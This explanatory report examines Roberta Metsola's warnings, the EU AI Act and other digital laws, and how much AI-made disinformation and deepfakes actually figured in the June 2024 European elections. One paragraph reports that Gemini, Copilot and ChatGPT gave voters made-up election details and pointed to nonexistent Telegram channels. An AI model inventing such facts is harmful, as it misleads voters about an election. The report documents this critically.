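# Roberta Metsola on AI, deepfakes and disinformation in the 2024 European elections

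## Metsola, the AI Act and the fear of deepfakes up to March 2024

Roberta Metsola, a Maltese politician of the centre-right European People's Party, has been President of the European Parliament since January 2022. The Parliament is the directly elected chamber of the European Union (EU), and voters in the 27 member countries chose its current members on 6–9 June 2024. That was the first European election since ChatGPT and similar tools had made generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or video on request) widely available. Officials in Brussels expected disinformation (false or misleading information spread to deceive) and foreign interference (covert or deceptive efforts by another state to influence a country's politics). They were particularly worried about deepfakes, which are images, videos or sound recordings made or altered with AI to pass for real. Metsola warned about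 disinformation repeatedly before the vote and named the EU's new AI law as one of the defences.

### The office and the election

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) elect their President by secret ballot for a renewable term of two and a half years, according to Parliament's elections website. Metsola won her second term in July 2024. The President chairs the plenary sittings, where all MEPs meet. She gives speakers the floor, closes debates, puts texts to the vote and announces the results. *European Parliament Presidents* (2019), a briefing from Parliament's research service (EPRS), adds that the President rules on whether amendments are admissible and is responsible for the security of the buildings. She and the President of the Council, which is made up of national ministers, sign every law that the two institutions adopt under the ordinary legislative procedure. She also presents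 Parliament's view of the agenda at the start of each European Council, the summit of national leaders.

Neither Metsola, as President of the European Parliament, nor Parliament itself can propose a law. Parliament and the Council jointly pass laws proposed by the European Commission, the EU's executive. Parliament can only ask the Commission to propose one, according to CDE Almería, an EU documentation centre in Spain. The Commission and national authorities enforce the EU's digital laws, so Metsola had no power to fine a platform or order it to remove a deepfake. Her influence on AI policy came from what she said in public and to the heads of government.

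According to the European Commission's *Report on the 2024 elections to the European Parliament* (2025), about 18,400 candidates stood for 720 seats, and some 180 million of nearly 360 million eligible voters cast ballots, a turnout of 50.74%. Each of the 27 member states organised its own vote under its own law, within a few common principles, and most of the campaigning was about national issues. Anyone hoping to mislead voters could therefore target any of 27 separate campaigns, and guarding against this required coordination among 27 sets of authorities. In polling, 78% of citizens said they were concerned about disinformation in elections, and 70% about covert influence by foreign countries.

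### The press conference of 14 June 2023

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The duties it imposes depend on the risk a system poses. It bans a few uses, places heavy requirements on those it lists as high-risk, requires transparency from some others and leaves most alone. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the national governments agreed their position in December 2022. Parliament adopted its own position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. The vote gave Parliament's negotiators a mandate for the talks with the governments that were needed before the text could become law. According to the European Parliament's *Tehisintellekti käsitlev õigusakt* (2023), the Estonian edition of the verbatim record, the MEP Dragoş Tudorache told the chamber that these talks would start the same night.

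Several of Parliament's amendments concerned elections. The European Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), records that MEPs expanded the high-risk list to include systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one, and the recommender systems that select what each user sees on major social media platforms. Generative systems such as ChatGPT would have to disclose that their output was AI-made, partly to help people tell deepfakes from real images. The final law kept the entry on elections but dropped the one on recommender systems.

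The verbatim record of the vote contains speeches only by Tudorache and Brando Benifei, the two rapporteurs, or MEPs responsible for steering the text through Parliament. Metsola gave her view at a press conference afterwards. She began by saying that she had asked ChatGPT what to say, then insisted that "emotions, will and judgement cannot be artificialized", as MaltaToday reported in *EU takes world’s first step in regulating AI*. She called the text "balanced and human-centred" and said the aim was to finish the law by the end of the year. According to IR Impact's *EU parliament approves first landmark AI regulation* (2023), she predicted that the act would "no doubt be setting the global standard for years to come". She said that legislators had to seize the opportunities of innovation rather than stand still, but that AI would continue to need "clear boundaries and limits".

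Metsola said that every advance in technology must go together with fundamental rights and democratic values. IR Impact paraphrases this remark. Novinite's *MEPs approved the first set of Regulations on Risk Management* (2023), from a Bulgarian news agency, quotes it directly as part of a longer statement, in which she adds that there could be no compromise on it. Novinite's English reads like a translation back from another language, though, so the quotation is a fair guide to her meaning but not to her exact words.

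Her phrase about democratic values was the closest she came to discussing elections. In the three reports, she does not mention deepfakes, disinformation or the European vote due a year later, even though the text she was presenting included a provision on systems that sway voters. In June 2023 she argued for the AI Act on the grounds that Europe would lead the world in regulating a technology while protecting rights.

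Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, sounded much like Metsola that week when he said, in a statement of 18 June 2023, that this was no time to press the pause button on AI. In *Artificial intelligence*, Breton (2023) also said that he expected the law to become applicable in 2026. He was recruiting companies for a voluntary "AI Pact" to cover the years in between. So the Commission was saying openly, a year before the 2024 election, that the AI Act would arrive too late for it.

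### The Šimečka recording

Slovakia held a parliamentary election on 30 September 2023. Michal Šimečka, then a vice-president of the European Parliament, led Progressive Slovakia, a liberal, pro-EU party. Shortly before the vote, an audio recording appeared online in which a voice like his discussed how to manipulate the election by buying votes from the country's Roma minority. The other voice resembled that of Monika Tódová, a well-known journalist.

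An opinion piece on Democracy Technologies, whose signatories mostly work in civic technology and political science, says the recording appeared on 28 September, two days before the vote. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, says it spread on social media the night before the vote. Both may be right, since a recording can appear one day and reach most of its audience the next. The opinion piece calls it a deepfake, while the Wilson Center calls it a likely one. Fact-checkers debunked it quickly, but people went on sharing it. Slovak law made a rebuttal harder by imposing a campaign silence on parties and media for the last 48 hours before voting, when the recording was circulating.

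Smer, the party of the former prime minister Robert Fico, won with about 23% of the vote, and Šimečka's party came second with about 18%. Nobody can show whether the recording affected this result, although many people linked the two. Measuring its effect would require knowing how many voters heard the recording, how many believed it, and how those who believed it would have voted otherwise. Neither the election result nor polls taken before the recording appeared can supply this information, because voters change their minds late for many reasons and other false stories were circulating in the same campaign. The Wilson Center notes that the candidate whom disinformation hit hardest lost, but concedes that nobody can prove disinformation was the main cause.

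European officials had reason to be alarmed even without that proof. The forgery was cheap to make, it was audio only, so there was no badly rendered face to give it away, and it came too late for a correction to catch up. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the Commission, said that deepfakes "could have a very destabilising role in an electoral campaign".

Some experts thought the fear was exaggerated. According to the Wilson Center, they argue that people have seen so much manipulated content that they are already sceptical of it. Distrusting every recording makes voters harder to fool, but it also leads them to doubt real recordings, and they may conclude that voting is not worth the trouble.

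### The final vote and the rules in force by June 2024

Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024, by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions, as BusinessToday reported in *MEPs adopt landmark law on artificial intelligence*. Metsola's statement repeated her themes of the previous June. *AI Act* (2024), a note by the Maltese law firm Chetcuti Cauchi, quotes her as saying "It means leadership, innovation & new avenues", "[b]ut equally respect for fundamental rights." ANSA's *European Parliament approves world's first AI law* (2024) adds that she was "proud" on behalf of MEPs. Neither source shows her linking the law to the election, which was less than three months away. She did so elsewhere in 2024, when she presented the EU's digital laws as an answer to disinformation.

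Some already doubted her prediction of a global standard. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI Act could have global impact* (2024) acknowledged that moving first is a significant advantage in regulating technology, but called global influence "by no means guaranteed". China was writing its own rules and had also made inroads in technical standards.

Timing was a more pressing matter for voters in June. Of the three EU laws that dealt with manipulation of the kind seen in Slovakia, only the Digital Services Act (DSA) was substantially in operation.

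| Rule | What it asks where elections are concerned | When it began to bind | Position on 6–9 June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Very large platforms and search engines must assess and reduce risks to elections | Late August 2023 for the first companies | Binding |
| Commission election guidelines under the DSA | Recommended measures, some on generative AI | Published March 2024; advice, not law | In use |
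| Political advertising regulation (2024/900) | Labels on political ads, limits on targeting | Articles 3 and 5(1) on 9 April 2024; the rest on 10 October 2025 | Almost none of it binding |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Marking of AI-made content, disclosure of deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Not in force |
| AI Act, Annex III | Systems meant to influence elections count as high-risk | 2 August 2026 as first adopted, since postponed | Not in force |

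The DSA covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must look for and reduce "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", wording that the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) takes from the law. These duties had applied for about five weeks when the Šimečka recording appeared. The law does not prohibit disinformation as such. For deepfakes, Article 35 lists prominent marking among the measures that a platform's response "may include", although Taylor Wessing's *The EU's high-stakes bet on taming deepfakes*, a law firm's commentary, says the article requires the largest platforms to mark them.

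The Commission's guidelines of March 2024 set out the measures it hoped platforms would take. Platforms could choose other means, but the underlying duty was enforceable. Before the vote, the Commission relied on that duty to send formal questions about generative AI to six platforms and two search engines, and to open proceedings against Meta and X over matters that included deceptive advertising and coordinated fake accounts.

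The regulation on political advertising would have let voters see who had paid for an advertisement and whether the sponsor had targeted it at them. But by June only two of its provisions applied, and neither addressed deepfakes. Article 3 contains definitions, and Article 5(1) stops companies from refusing a European party's advertising solely because of where in the EU the party is based.

The AI Act, which Metsola signed, is dated 13 June 2024, four days after the polls closed. It entered into force on 1 August, as Roccia noted in *Scrutiny continues as the AI Act reaches implementation*, and its first provisions, including the bans on certain manipulative techniques, applied from February 2025. Article 50, on transparency, applied from August 2026. It requires companies that provide generative systems to mark the output in a machine-detectable form, as far as technically feasible. Companies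 with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to do so, according to Reed Smith's *Always read the label*. People and organisations that use such a system, whom the law calls deployers, must disclose that an image, recording or video is a deepfake. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are dated 20 July 2026, thirteen days before these duties took effect.

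Even if Article 50 had been fully in force, it would have been poorly suited to dealing with the Slovak forgery. The duty to disclose does not cover people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and a forger who hides his identity is not going to attach a label. The marking duty looks more useful because it applies to the maker of the tool, but it helps only if the forger used a compliant tool and the mark survived copying.

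The high-risk listing is also narrow. It covers systems *intended* to influence an election or people's votes, but not software that only helps a campaign with its logistics. A company building a system to persuade voters would face strict requirements before selling it. A general voice-cloning program sold for dubbing films would probably fall outside the list, even if someone else then used it against a candidate.

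## Her warnings and Parliament's campaign before the June 2024 vote

On 21 March 2024, eight days after MEPs approved the AI Act, Metsola addressed the heads of government at the European Council in Brussels. According to the European Parliament's *Metsola at the European Council*, a set of English extracts, she said that actors "hostile to the European project" were pushing disinformation and propaganda in many member states, and that the June election would be "a test of our systems". She counted the Digital Markets Act, the DSA, the AI Act and the new rules on political advertising and media freedom among the EU's defences. She also wanted politicians to engage with the platforms and to argue better online. But she concluded that the best tool against disinformation was to deliver results that people could see.

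*Discorso della Presidente del Parlamento europeo Roberta Metsola* (Metsola, 2024), the full text in Italian, contains two remarks missing from those extracts. Metsola warned that hostile actors were targeting particular sections of society with false stories about Europe, in a way never seen before in a European election. She also said that as soon as legislators pass a law, they face a new digital reality. This second remark is the closest she came in the speech to treating AI as a threat, since she mentioned AI only when naming the AI Act.

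On 3 April she spoke at an event that the Italian news agency ANSA held in Parliament's Brussels building. Baccini (2024), in *Metsola against disinformation and extremists at European elections*, reports that she warned of outside players trying to disrupt the vote and said that interference had returned "in the last few days". Baccini takes this as a reference to "Moscowgate", the affair over suspected Kremlin influence among MEPs. Metsola spent more time on young people who have access to all the world's information and are more sceptical than before. Some of them might vote for "extremists", and she wanted someone to explain that those parties would vote against Erasmus, research, housing and employment.

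Metsola singled out Russia after meeting the Portuguese prime minister in Lisbon on 19 April. She said its disinformation campaigns were "no longer just a threat" but a reality to fight together, according to Notícias ao Minuto's *Metsola calls for defence of democracy against "Russian disinformation"* (2024).

Metsola gave her broadest warning in a Reuters interview on 23 April, as news broke that German police had arrested an MEP's aide on suspicion of spying for China. Blenkinsop reports in *Lies, deceit to weigh heavily on EU vote, warns parliament head* that she expected disinformation to feature "very heavily" in the vote. She listed Russia, China and Iran as potential sources, then added parties and organisations inside the EU that tried to win votes with lies. "We've maybe ignored that for far too long," she said. Blenkinsop paraphrases her as saying that new EU laws would not be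 enough and that somebody had to counter the false narrative, even though a "black and white campaign" is easier to run than one in shades of grey.

In a May interview for Parliament's social media channels, Metsola spoke of forces "both inside and outside Europe" that saw Europe's existence as a threat. Parliament's write-up, *European elections*, opens with the AI Act as an example of how Parliament affects daily life, but that passage was written by the editors and does not quote her.

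### How much of this was about AI

None of these speeches and interviews quotes Metsola on deepfakes or on the use of AI to deceive voters. The closest is the Reuters report, in which Blenkinsop mentions "fake images" while explaining what the DSA requires of platforms. He does not put the words in quotation marks, and it is unclear whether he or Metsola raised the subject.

She warned that hostile states, mainly Russia, and parties at home would deceive voters with propaganda and false stories about Europe, spread on social media. She was more specific about who would do this than about how. Her remedies were to answer false claims and point to the EU's results. This is a sensible response when people believe that the EU does nothing for them, but it is not much use against a forged recording like the Slovak one, because listeners can't tell from the EU's legislative record whether a voice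 is real.

Věra Jourová, the Commission's Vice-President for Values and Transparency, was much more direct. On 12 March she told MEPs that she had asked the political groups to resist the temptation of deepfakes, according to Agence Europe's *DSA, AI Act and transparency register, Věra Jourová takes stock of tools*. She was therefore worried about how ordinary European parties might use the technology, as well as about Moscow. She added that most of the big platforms, though not X, had promised to act against deepfakes during elections. Digital Watch's *EU concerned about deepfakes in elections* reports her warning that a deepfake takes only 30 minutes to make. On 15 May, according to *Youth, social media and the European elections* (Laaninen, 2024), she said that disinformation was "cheaper to produce with artificial intelligence", and the Commission warned of deepfake video or audio clips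 that would discredit candidates shortly before the vote, much as in the Slovak case.

Jourová also said that Russia had a separate strategy for each member state and invested more where it could influence more people cheaply, as in Slovakia or Bulgaria, according to a Czech news agency report on European Newsroom. Cheaper fakes would presumably let Russia target more countries, although she did not make that connection in the report.

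Their jobs may explain the difference between the two women. Jourová was responsible for the Commission's work on disinformation. Metsola was trying to raise turnout, and telling people that they could not trust what they heard might have discouraged some of them from voting.

The laws she listed also offered less protection than they seemed to. Only the DSA obliged companies to deal with disinformation about the June election. The Digital Markets Act is a competition law for the largest platforms, and the AI Act, most of the media freedom rules and nearly all the rules on political advertising did not yet apply. The European Parliament's *European elections*, a joint statement by the EU institutions, made the same list look stronger than it was. It names the AI Act and the advertising rules alongside the DSA under the heading "New EU legislation in place", and states only in the next paragraph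 that the DSA is the one "already fully applicable".

### Videos, a leaflet and a website

Based on earlier national elections, Parliament's communication staff expected and prepared for claims that the vote was rigged, false instructions on how to vote, and attempts to deepen quarrels over controversial subjects. Parliament's spokesperson, Delphine Colard, described these preparations at a conference session in December 2024, in a transcript published as Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #170 2024 Year of All Elections* (2024).

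Their main response was prebunking, which means teaching people manipulation techniques before they encounter them. Parliament made a series of short videos in the EU's 24 official languages, and the EU's diplomatic service helped add other languages, including Ukrainian, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Each video explained a technique, such as polarising an audience or flooding it with contradictory versions of the same event. Colard played one about emotion, which lasted about 40 seconds. Its narrator explained that people who feel anger, fear or excitement are more likely to press "like" or "share" without checking, and advised viewers to pause and to question online whatever they would question face to face.

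If that video is typical, the videos include no advice on how to spot a synthetic voice or face. There is a case for leaving it out, because advice on visual flaws goes out of date with each new generation of software, whereas forged recordings and misleadingly edited real ones both depend on viewers reacting too fast.

Parliament also published a leaflet with ten tips against disinformation. The official election website had a section on "free and fair elections", which drew on Estonian and Nordic examples and explained how each country protected its vote. Staff ran workshops for journalists, teachers, youth groups and content creators, wrote a guide for MEPs, and reached first-time voters through Parliament's school programmes. BusinessNow.mt's *European Parliament to establish TikTok presence despite app's ban on corporate phones* puts the budget of the whole communication strategy at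 €37 million. Most of the strategy was about getting people to vote.

### Whether prebunking works

The videos are based on inoculation theory, which is modelled on vaccination. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* describes how a video first warns viewers that someone may try to manipulate them, then refutes the technique in advance, and then shows a harmless "microdose" of it. The examples are funny and non-political, such as a clip from *Family Guy*, so that nobody feels the lesson is aimed at their own party.

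The best test in a European setting is *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested videos similar to Parliament's, which Google, its unit Jigsaw and the non-profit Moonshot had made for the same election and which reached more than 120 million YouTube users. Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, they ran 13 surveys in 12 countries with about 19,700 people aged 45 and over. They randomly assigned each participant to watch either a video on one manipulation technique (scapegoating, taking information out of context, or discrediting opponents by personal attack) or a minute of Lionel Messi's career highlights. Everyone then rated a mixture of manipulative and harmless posts.

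People who had seen a prebunking video were better at telling the two kinds of post apart and naming the technique, and were more careful about what they would share. The effects were small. Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, ranged from about 0.08 to 0.38. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random viewer of the prebunking video would outscore a random viewer of the football clip between 52 and 61 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The 50-second videos worked more consistently than the 20-second versions.

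Several things weaken even this result. Participants rated the posts minutes after watching, when the lesson was fresh, and some of the researchers work for Jigsaw or Moonshot, which made the videos. Only about 3% of those asked remembered seeing the video, or another from the campaign, in the previous three months, although the paid campaign had run in just five of the 12 countries. The sample was also aged 45 and over, so it cannot represent the first-time voters Parliament was especially keen to reach.

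It is harder to find out whether people behave differently afterwards. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) bought advertising on Twitter/X in 2021 and 2022 to show a 30-second video on emotional manipulation, which was also the subject of the clip that Colard played. They assigned 967,640 users to receive either the video or a control clip, and found no meaningful difference in what the two groups posted. In the first of their two studies, about 0.47% of the links posted by each group led to unreliable sites. But because of the way the platform matched advertisements to users, only around 7.5% of the assigned users saw either clip, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. They also cite an earlier result that is more worrying for an election campaign, in which the benefit of the same video faded within 48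 hours.

Explaining facts in advance may have a longer-lasting effect than teaching people about manipulation techniques. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024), researchers gave American voters short articles rebutting particular election rumours before the 2024 presidential vote. The pollster YouGov surveyed 4,293 registered voters in early August and 3,520 of them again about two weeks later. The articles lowered belief in the rumours, and the effect remained in the second survey. They also raised confidence in the election as a whole, but that gain did not last.

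This modestly supports Parliament's web pages explaining how countries run and protect their votes. Voters who already know the rules are harder to fool with false voting instructions. For the videos, the evidence supports a small and probably brief improvement in judgement, which is a reason to show them repeatedly and close to polling day.

### The TikTok account

Parliament also spread its videos on TikTok, an app it had banned from its own staff's devices a year earlier. Metsola and the secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, decided on the ban, which was announced to some 8,000 employees in a note at the end of February 2023, according to The Vibes' *EU Parliament bans TikTok on work devices* (2023), an AFP report. From 20 March, nobody could use or install TikTok on staff phones, tablets or laptops, and Parliament would also block the app's website on its network. MEPs and their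 assistants were only "strongly recommended" to remove it from their personal devices. Parliament imposed the ban to protect data, because TikTok belongs to the Chinese company ByteDance and had admitted that some employees in China could see European users' data. TikTok called such bans misguided.

MEPs went further in a 2023 resolution, recommending a ban on TikTok at all levels of national government and in the EU institutions, according to the European Parliament's *Foreign Interference*. Parliament kept its staff ban, but in early 2024, as the election approached, its press office announced that the institution would open a TikTok account "without initially using European Parliament devices and networks". The European Conservative's *European Parliament Using TikTok During Election Despite EU's Own Ban* quotes the statement from Euractiv.

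Metsola posted her first TikTok in late February 2024. Her videos showed her making Belgian waffles, miming to Taylor Swift and promoting Twistees, a Maltese snack. She defended her decision to use the app in a Euronews interview in April (Jones, *EU election candidates face a TikTok conundrum*). She said four countries would let people vote at 16 and one at 17, and she did not want these young voters to "get their news potentially from propaganda or misinformation sources". She hoped teenagers scrolling through the app would see something they liked and decide to vote. Parliament's press service similarly said it wanted to offer reliable content and respond to disinformation about the institution.

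Unlike Metsola, Ursula von der Leyen, the lead candidate of their political family, chose to campaign without TikTok, her team confirmed. In a debate in Maastricht in late April, she refused to rule out banning it across the EU. "We know exactly the danger of TikTok," she said. Raphaël Glucksmann, who led the French Socialist list, gave up an account with 60,000 followers to be consistent with his stance on China. Others followed Metsola's reasoning. Hannah Neumann, a German Green, told Bermingham in *China's TikTok ticks voter reach box for Europe's politicians* that she was still working to make the platform less toxic but that, until someone pulled the plug, "we also need to battle within the system". The Commission still had no account in September 2026, although To Vima reported that at least one commissioner wanted a review.

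Much of the fear of staying off TikTok concerned the far right. Jordan Bardella, the lead candidate of France's Rassemblement National, had 1.2 million followers there. *From Brussels to the "for you" page* (Ferro-Santos and Sepúlveda, 2026) gives some idea of whether joining him was worthwhile. The researchers searched TikTok in January 2025 for all 719 sitting MEPs and found accounts for 374, or 52%. Each extra year of age lowered the odds of having an account by about 8%, while ideology made no clear difference once they allowed for other factors. Of the MEPs with accounts, 242 posted at least once from 27 May to 5 June 2024, the part of the campaign common to all member states, and the researchers could collect data on 194 of them.

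Those 194 posted 1,865 videos in the ten days. Ferro-Santos and Sepúlveda report an average of 4,577 likes for a campaign video, against 4,832 for all the videos the same accounts had ever posted, and conclude that bursts of campaign posting did not raise engagement. But dividing the study's total likes by its total videos gives about 3,860 for the campaign and 2,850 overall, which would make the campaign videos more popular. Averaging by account rather than by video might explain the discrepancy. The individual cases fit the researchers' conclusion better. The Italian MEP Isabella Tovaglieri posted less during the campaign and got more likes per video, while the Cypriot Fidias Panayiotou posted heavily and got fewer than usual.

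Attention was concentrated whichever average is used. About 62% of the accounts had fewer than 10,000 followers, only Bardella's had more than a million, and Patriots for Europe, the right-wing group to which his party belongs, collected the most likes. A politician who joined in February 2024 to compete for teenagers' attention started far behind. Metsola had the advantage of a well-known office, but likes do not show viewers' ages or whether they voted, so the study cannot establish whether her account did what she wanted.

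### Her own rule, and her own rivals

Critics accused Parliament of breaking its own rule, and the charge extended to Metsola because she had helped make the rule. Bermingham wrote that Parliament and its members were "sidestepping their own restrictions". This is hard to sustain on the rule's wording, because the ban applied to staff devices and Parliament's network, while MEPs received only a recommendation. Other politicians, including the German Social Democrat Gabriele Bischoff and the Greens' lead candidates, reduced the risk by keeping a separate phone just for TikTok. None of these reports records which device Metsola used.

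The charge of inconsistency is stronger. In 2023 Metsola signed off on a warning that colleagues should avoid TikTok, and in 2024 she was encouraging teenagers to find her there. One can fairly answer that the espionage risk is different, because a parliamentary phone holds confidential messages and a teenager's does not. But that does not address the other worry, that a company under Chinese influence decides what millions of young voters see. Her defence on that point was that young voters were already on the app, and her absence would only have removed her from what it showed them.

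A more awkward objection is that Metsola was a candidate talking about her competitors. She was running for re-election in Malta for the Nationalist Party when she told Reuters that parties inside the EU lied to win votes. During the campaign she called for more European spending on defence. Lovin Malta's *We Will Keep On Stopping You, PL's Steve Ellul Tells Roberta Metsola* reports that Malta's governing Labour Party attacked her for this, that she published a video warning of "dangerous" political spin, and that the Labour candidate Steve Ellul replied that she wanted Europeans to finance war through their taxes. Ellul's version is loaded, but it describes a position she really held, and such hostile descriptions are common in election campaigns. Her own claim that "extremists" would vote against housing and employment was not neutral either. Lovin Malta's *Roberta Metsola Takes Shots At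 Maltese Government While Lip-Syncing Taylor Swift* describes a TikTok video in which she mimed the line "Who's afraid of little old me" at the Maltese authorities, after the broadcasting regulator had urged caution in reporting on her.

Leaving domestic parties out of the warning would have made it less accurate. Her defenders could also point to a Labour advertisement from the same campaign, which used her remark in the Israeli parliament that "in the past months I have had to talk about war". Lovin Malta noted that it left out her next sentence, that the basis and the objective of the European project was peace. The advertisement used the out-of-context technique from the Google videos, and no foreign power was involved. Jourová, who was not a candidate, also told MEPs that Putin needed "mouths to speak in the national languages" and that some of these sat in parliaments and governments.

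Metsola did not always distinguish false or doctored claims from unwelcome opinions. These reports don't show her asking a platform to remove a rival's claims, and her usual remedy was to answer them. But in her March speech she moved within a few sentences from propaganda and disinformation to an appeal not to "blame Brussels for all that is wrong", and a Eurosceptic voter could reasonably have thought she was counting his opinion among the threats.

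## What AI-made disinformation did in the June 2024 vote

Fact-checkers and officials found a great deal of disinformation around the European vote of 6–9 June 2024, but AI had produced little of it. The fullest official account is the European Commission's *Known information interference operations during the June 2024 elections* (2024), a memo prepared under Jourová's authority for a meeting of national election officials on 11 October. It draws on the EU's diplomatic service and cybersecurity agency, national authorities, fact-checkers, the platforms' own reports and two surveys of political parties. These sources define disinformation slightly differently, so their figures cannot be combined into one total. The memo's overall finding was that "no major information interference operation capable of disrupting the elections" had been found.

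Metsola was right that disinformation would feature heavily in the campaign. The European Digital Media Observatory, a network of more than 50 fact-checking organisations, tracked the share of its members' articles that dealt with false stories about the EU. Its *Final Report* (2024) shows that this share rose from 5% in January to 15% in May, the highest since monitoring began a year earlier. Some stories claimed that French soldiers were already dying in Ukraine or that migrants were seizing power. Others claimed that ballots with a hole or a clipped corner were invalid, although the mark was meant to help visually impaired voters.

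AI-made content did not grow along with other disinformation. It made up about 4% of the disinformation that EDMO's members checked in the weeks before the vote, compared with 5% in the preceding months. EDMO had recruited a pool of AI experts for 3–10 June because fact-checkers feared a last-minute audio forgery like the Slovak one, but nobody had to call on them.

### Counting the viral cases

EDMO's percentages are based on fact-checkers' articles, so they don't measure how many people saw each fake. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, looked for viral cases instead. They found 11 cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the European election and the French snap parliamentary election of 30 June and 7 July combined, and 16 in the British general election of July 2024, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that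 AI generated content impacted recent European elections*.

Any such count depends on how a case is defined. A study published by DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, identified 14 AI cases in France alone, in 482 news articles dated between January and 12 July 2024. It covered a longer period and included parody and voter profiling.

The Alan Turing Institute later told the British Parliament that it had found no conclusive evidence that AI-made disinformation meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. There was little AI-made material compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with the message. The fakes therefore reinforced existing divisions more than they swayed undecided voters. Carter reports that the researchers were more worried about realistic parody, because a joke can carry misleading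 claims about an election.

### Who used AI

European parties and their supporters accounted for much of the documented AI use. Investigators collected 131 examples of unlabelled AI-generated content that parties, mainly France's Rassemblement National and Italy's Lega, had shared. Many of the images showed EU flags and institutions, and Lega's advertisements reached an estimated three million users of Meta's platforms. European parties had signed a code of conduct for the election that provided for clear labels on such material. When the European Commission surveyed parties afterwards, only one, from the Netherlands, confirmed using AI.

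An unlabelled picture of a burning flag is propaganda, but few people would mistake it for a news photograph. Other material was closer to a deepfake. TikTok accounts showed invented members of the Le Pen family dancing, and a song for Rassemblement National imitated Céline Dion's voice. CopyCop, an operation with Russian links, published YouTube videos that used AI-generated faces and voices to impersonate French and EU leaders. Officials had feared this kind of forgery, but the memo includes no audience figures for the videos.

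AI also misinformed people without anyone intending it. The organisations Democracy Reporting International and Correctiv asked Google Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT about the election. The chatbots gave made-up information, got details about candidates wrong and recommended Telegram channels that did not exist.

### How Doppelganger worked

Doppelganger, a Russian operation running since at least 2022, shows how much deception was possible without AI. An FBI affidavit and a group of media outlets traced it to a Russian company, the Social Design Agency. For the European election, its operators impersonated seven real news outlets and used 47 other fake outlets. On these sites they published more than 100 articles mentioning the vote. Thousands of fake accounts on X and Facebook then posted links to bring in readers, mostly in France and Germany. The posts attacked support for Ukraine,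 discredited governments and played on fear of Western decline.

Doppelganger's operators bought several OpenAI accounts, using five email addresses, and used them to generate or edit text alongside their manual work. Without AI they would have needed more staff time, but the cloned sites and fake accounts would have worked in the same way. Meta judged that Russian operations had made "only incremental productivity and content-generation gains" from generative AI, and OpenAI found no meaningful increase in their audiences. Both companies sell or distribute AI tools and have reason to play down the harm, but Doppelganger's reliance on cloned sites and fake accounts supports their findings.

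Investigators found more than 1,200 posts on X in June 2024 that followed Doppelganger's pattern, with over four million views in total, or roughly 3,300 per post. A view means only that a post appeared on someone's screen, and that person may not have had a vote in the election.

Other operations relied on hacking or on wasting people's time. In April and May, hackers broke into the websites of the Czech and Polish news agencies and planted false reports, including one that Prime Minister Donald Tusk was mobilising Poles to go to Ukraine. An operation called Overload sent fake content to 800 newsrooms and fact-checking organisations, asking them to investigate it. The recipients published more than 250 articles debunking the material, and taking up their time was part of the operators' aim. Pro-Russian hackers also knocked public websites offline for short periods. Meta reported that most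 of the threats it had found around the election were domestic, which supports Metsola's decision to include domestic parties in her warning.

### What the counts miss

Fact-checkers work mostly from public posts, so they count a forged voice message in a family WhatsApp group only if somebody sends it to them. In *The Election Year 2024 and Tech Policy around the World*, a report for the democracy organisation International IDEA, Calabrese and Müller list direct messaging among the new problems of that year's elections.

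The counts are also more likely to miss good forgeries than bad ones, because a convincing fake may pass as genuine and AI-written text usually looks like any other text. The 4% is therefore a minimum for AI's share of the disinformation that fact-checkers examined. A single decisive forgery is still unlikely to have gone unnoticed in June, because a recording that reaches millions of voters also reaches journalists and the person whose voice it imitates. It is harder to rule out large numbers of fakes that each reached few people.

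Reach does not show how many votes changed, and this was also true of the Slovak recording. The three million users Lega reached may have included many who already supported the party, and others whom the images put off.

### Exaggerated or prevented

One explanation is that officials had overestimated the threat. In *AI-pocalypse Now?*, an analysis for the Munich Security Conference, Carr and Köhler (2024) concluded that AI-enabled campaigns had been "both less prevalent and less impactful than widely expected". Russia already had cheap methods that worked fairly well, such as fake news sites, which don't require voice cloning.

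Tommaso Canetta, who coordinates EDMO's fact-checking, argues that the readiness of institutions, platforms and fact-checkers "could have deterred malicious actors" from a major attempt in the last days before the vote. Fact-checkers and campaign groups sent the platforms 18 urgent notifications through a special channel. In 12 cases, the platforms removed or banned at least some of the content or accounts. OpenAI and Microsoft restricted what users could ask their tools to produce.

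But platforms took no visible action on 45% of 1,321 posts that fact-checkers had identified as disinformation, according to the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita. Meta acted on about 80% and YouTube on only 25%. According to Agence Europe's *European elections avoided pitfall of massive online disinformation according to EDPB report*, platforms such as Meta improved their moderation after signing the EU's voluntary code on disinformation, but nobody can link the changes directly to the Commission's guidelines.

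Doppelganger also counts against the deterrence argument, because it continued even after investigators had repeatedly exposed it. It seems unlikely that Europe's readiness deterred Russia from using deepfakes but not from running cloned newspapers. The British figures are weaker evidence against deterrence. Britain is outside the DSA, and the Turing researchers found no meaningful effect on its election either.

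Evidence of failed attempts could settle whether preparation worked or the threat was exaggerated. If preparation worked, the records of platforms and AI companies should contain deepfakes blocked before they spread, or accounts closed while their owners were making them. Internal documents from groups like the Social Design Agency might show that planners dropped a forgery because they expected exposure. If the threat was exaggerated, the same records should show few attempts, or attempts that found no audience even where nobody intervened. Based on the public evidence, exaggeration is the better explanation for June 2024, at least for deepfakes, though this judgement is limited to the tools and habits of that year.

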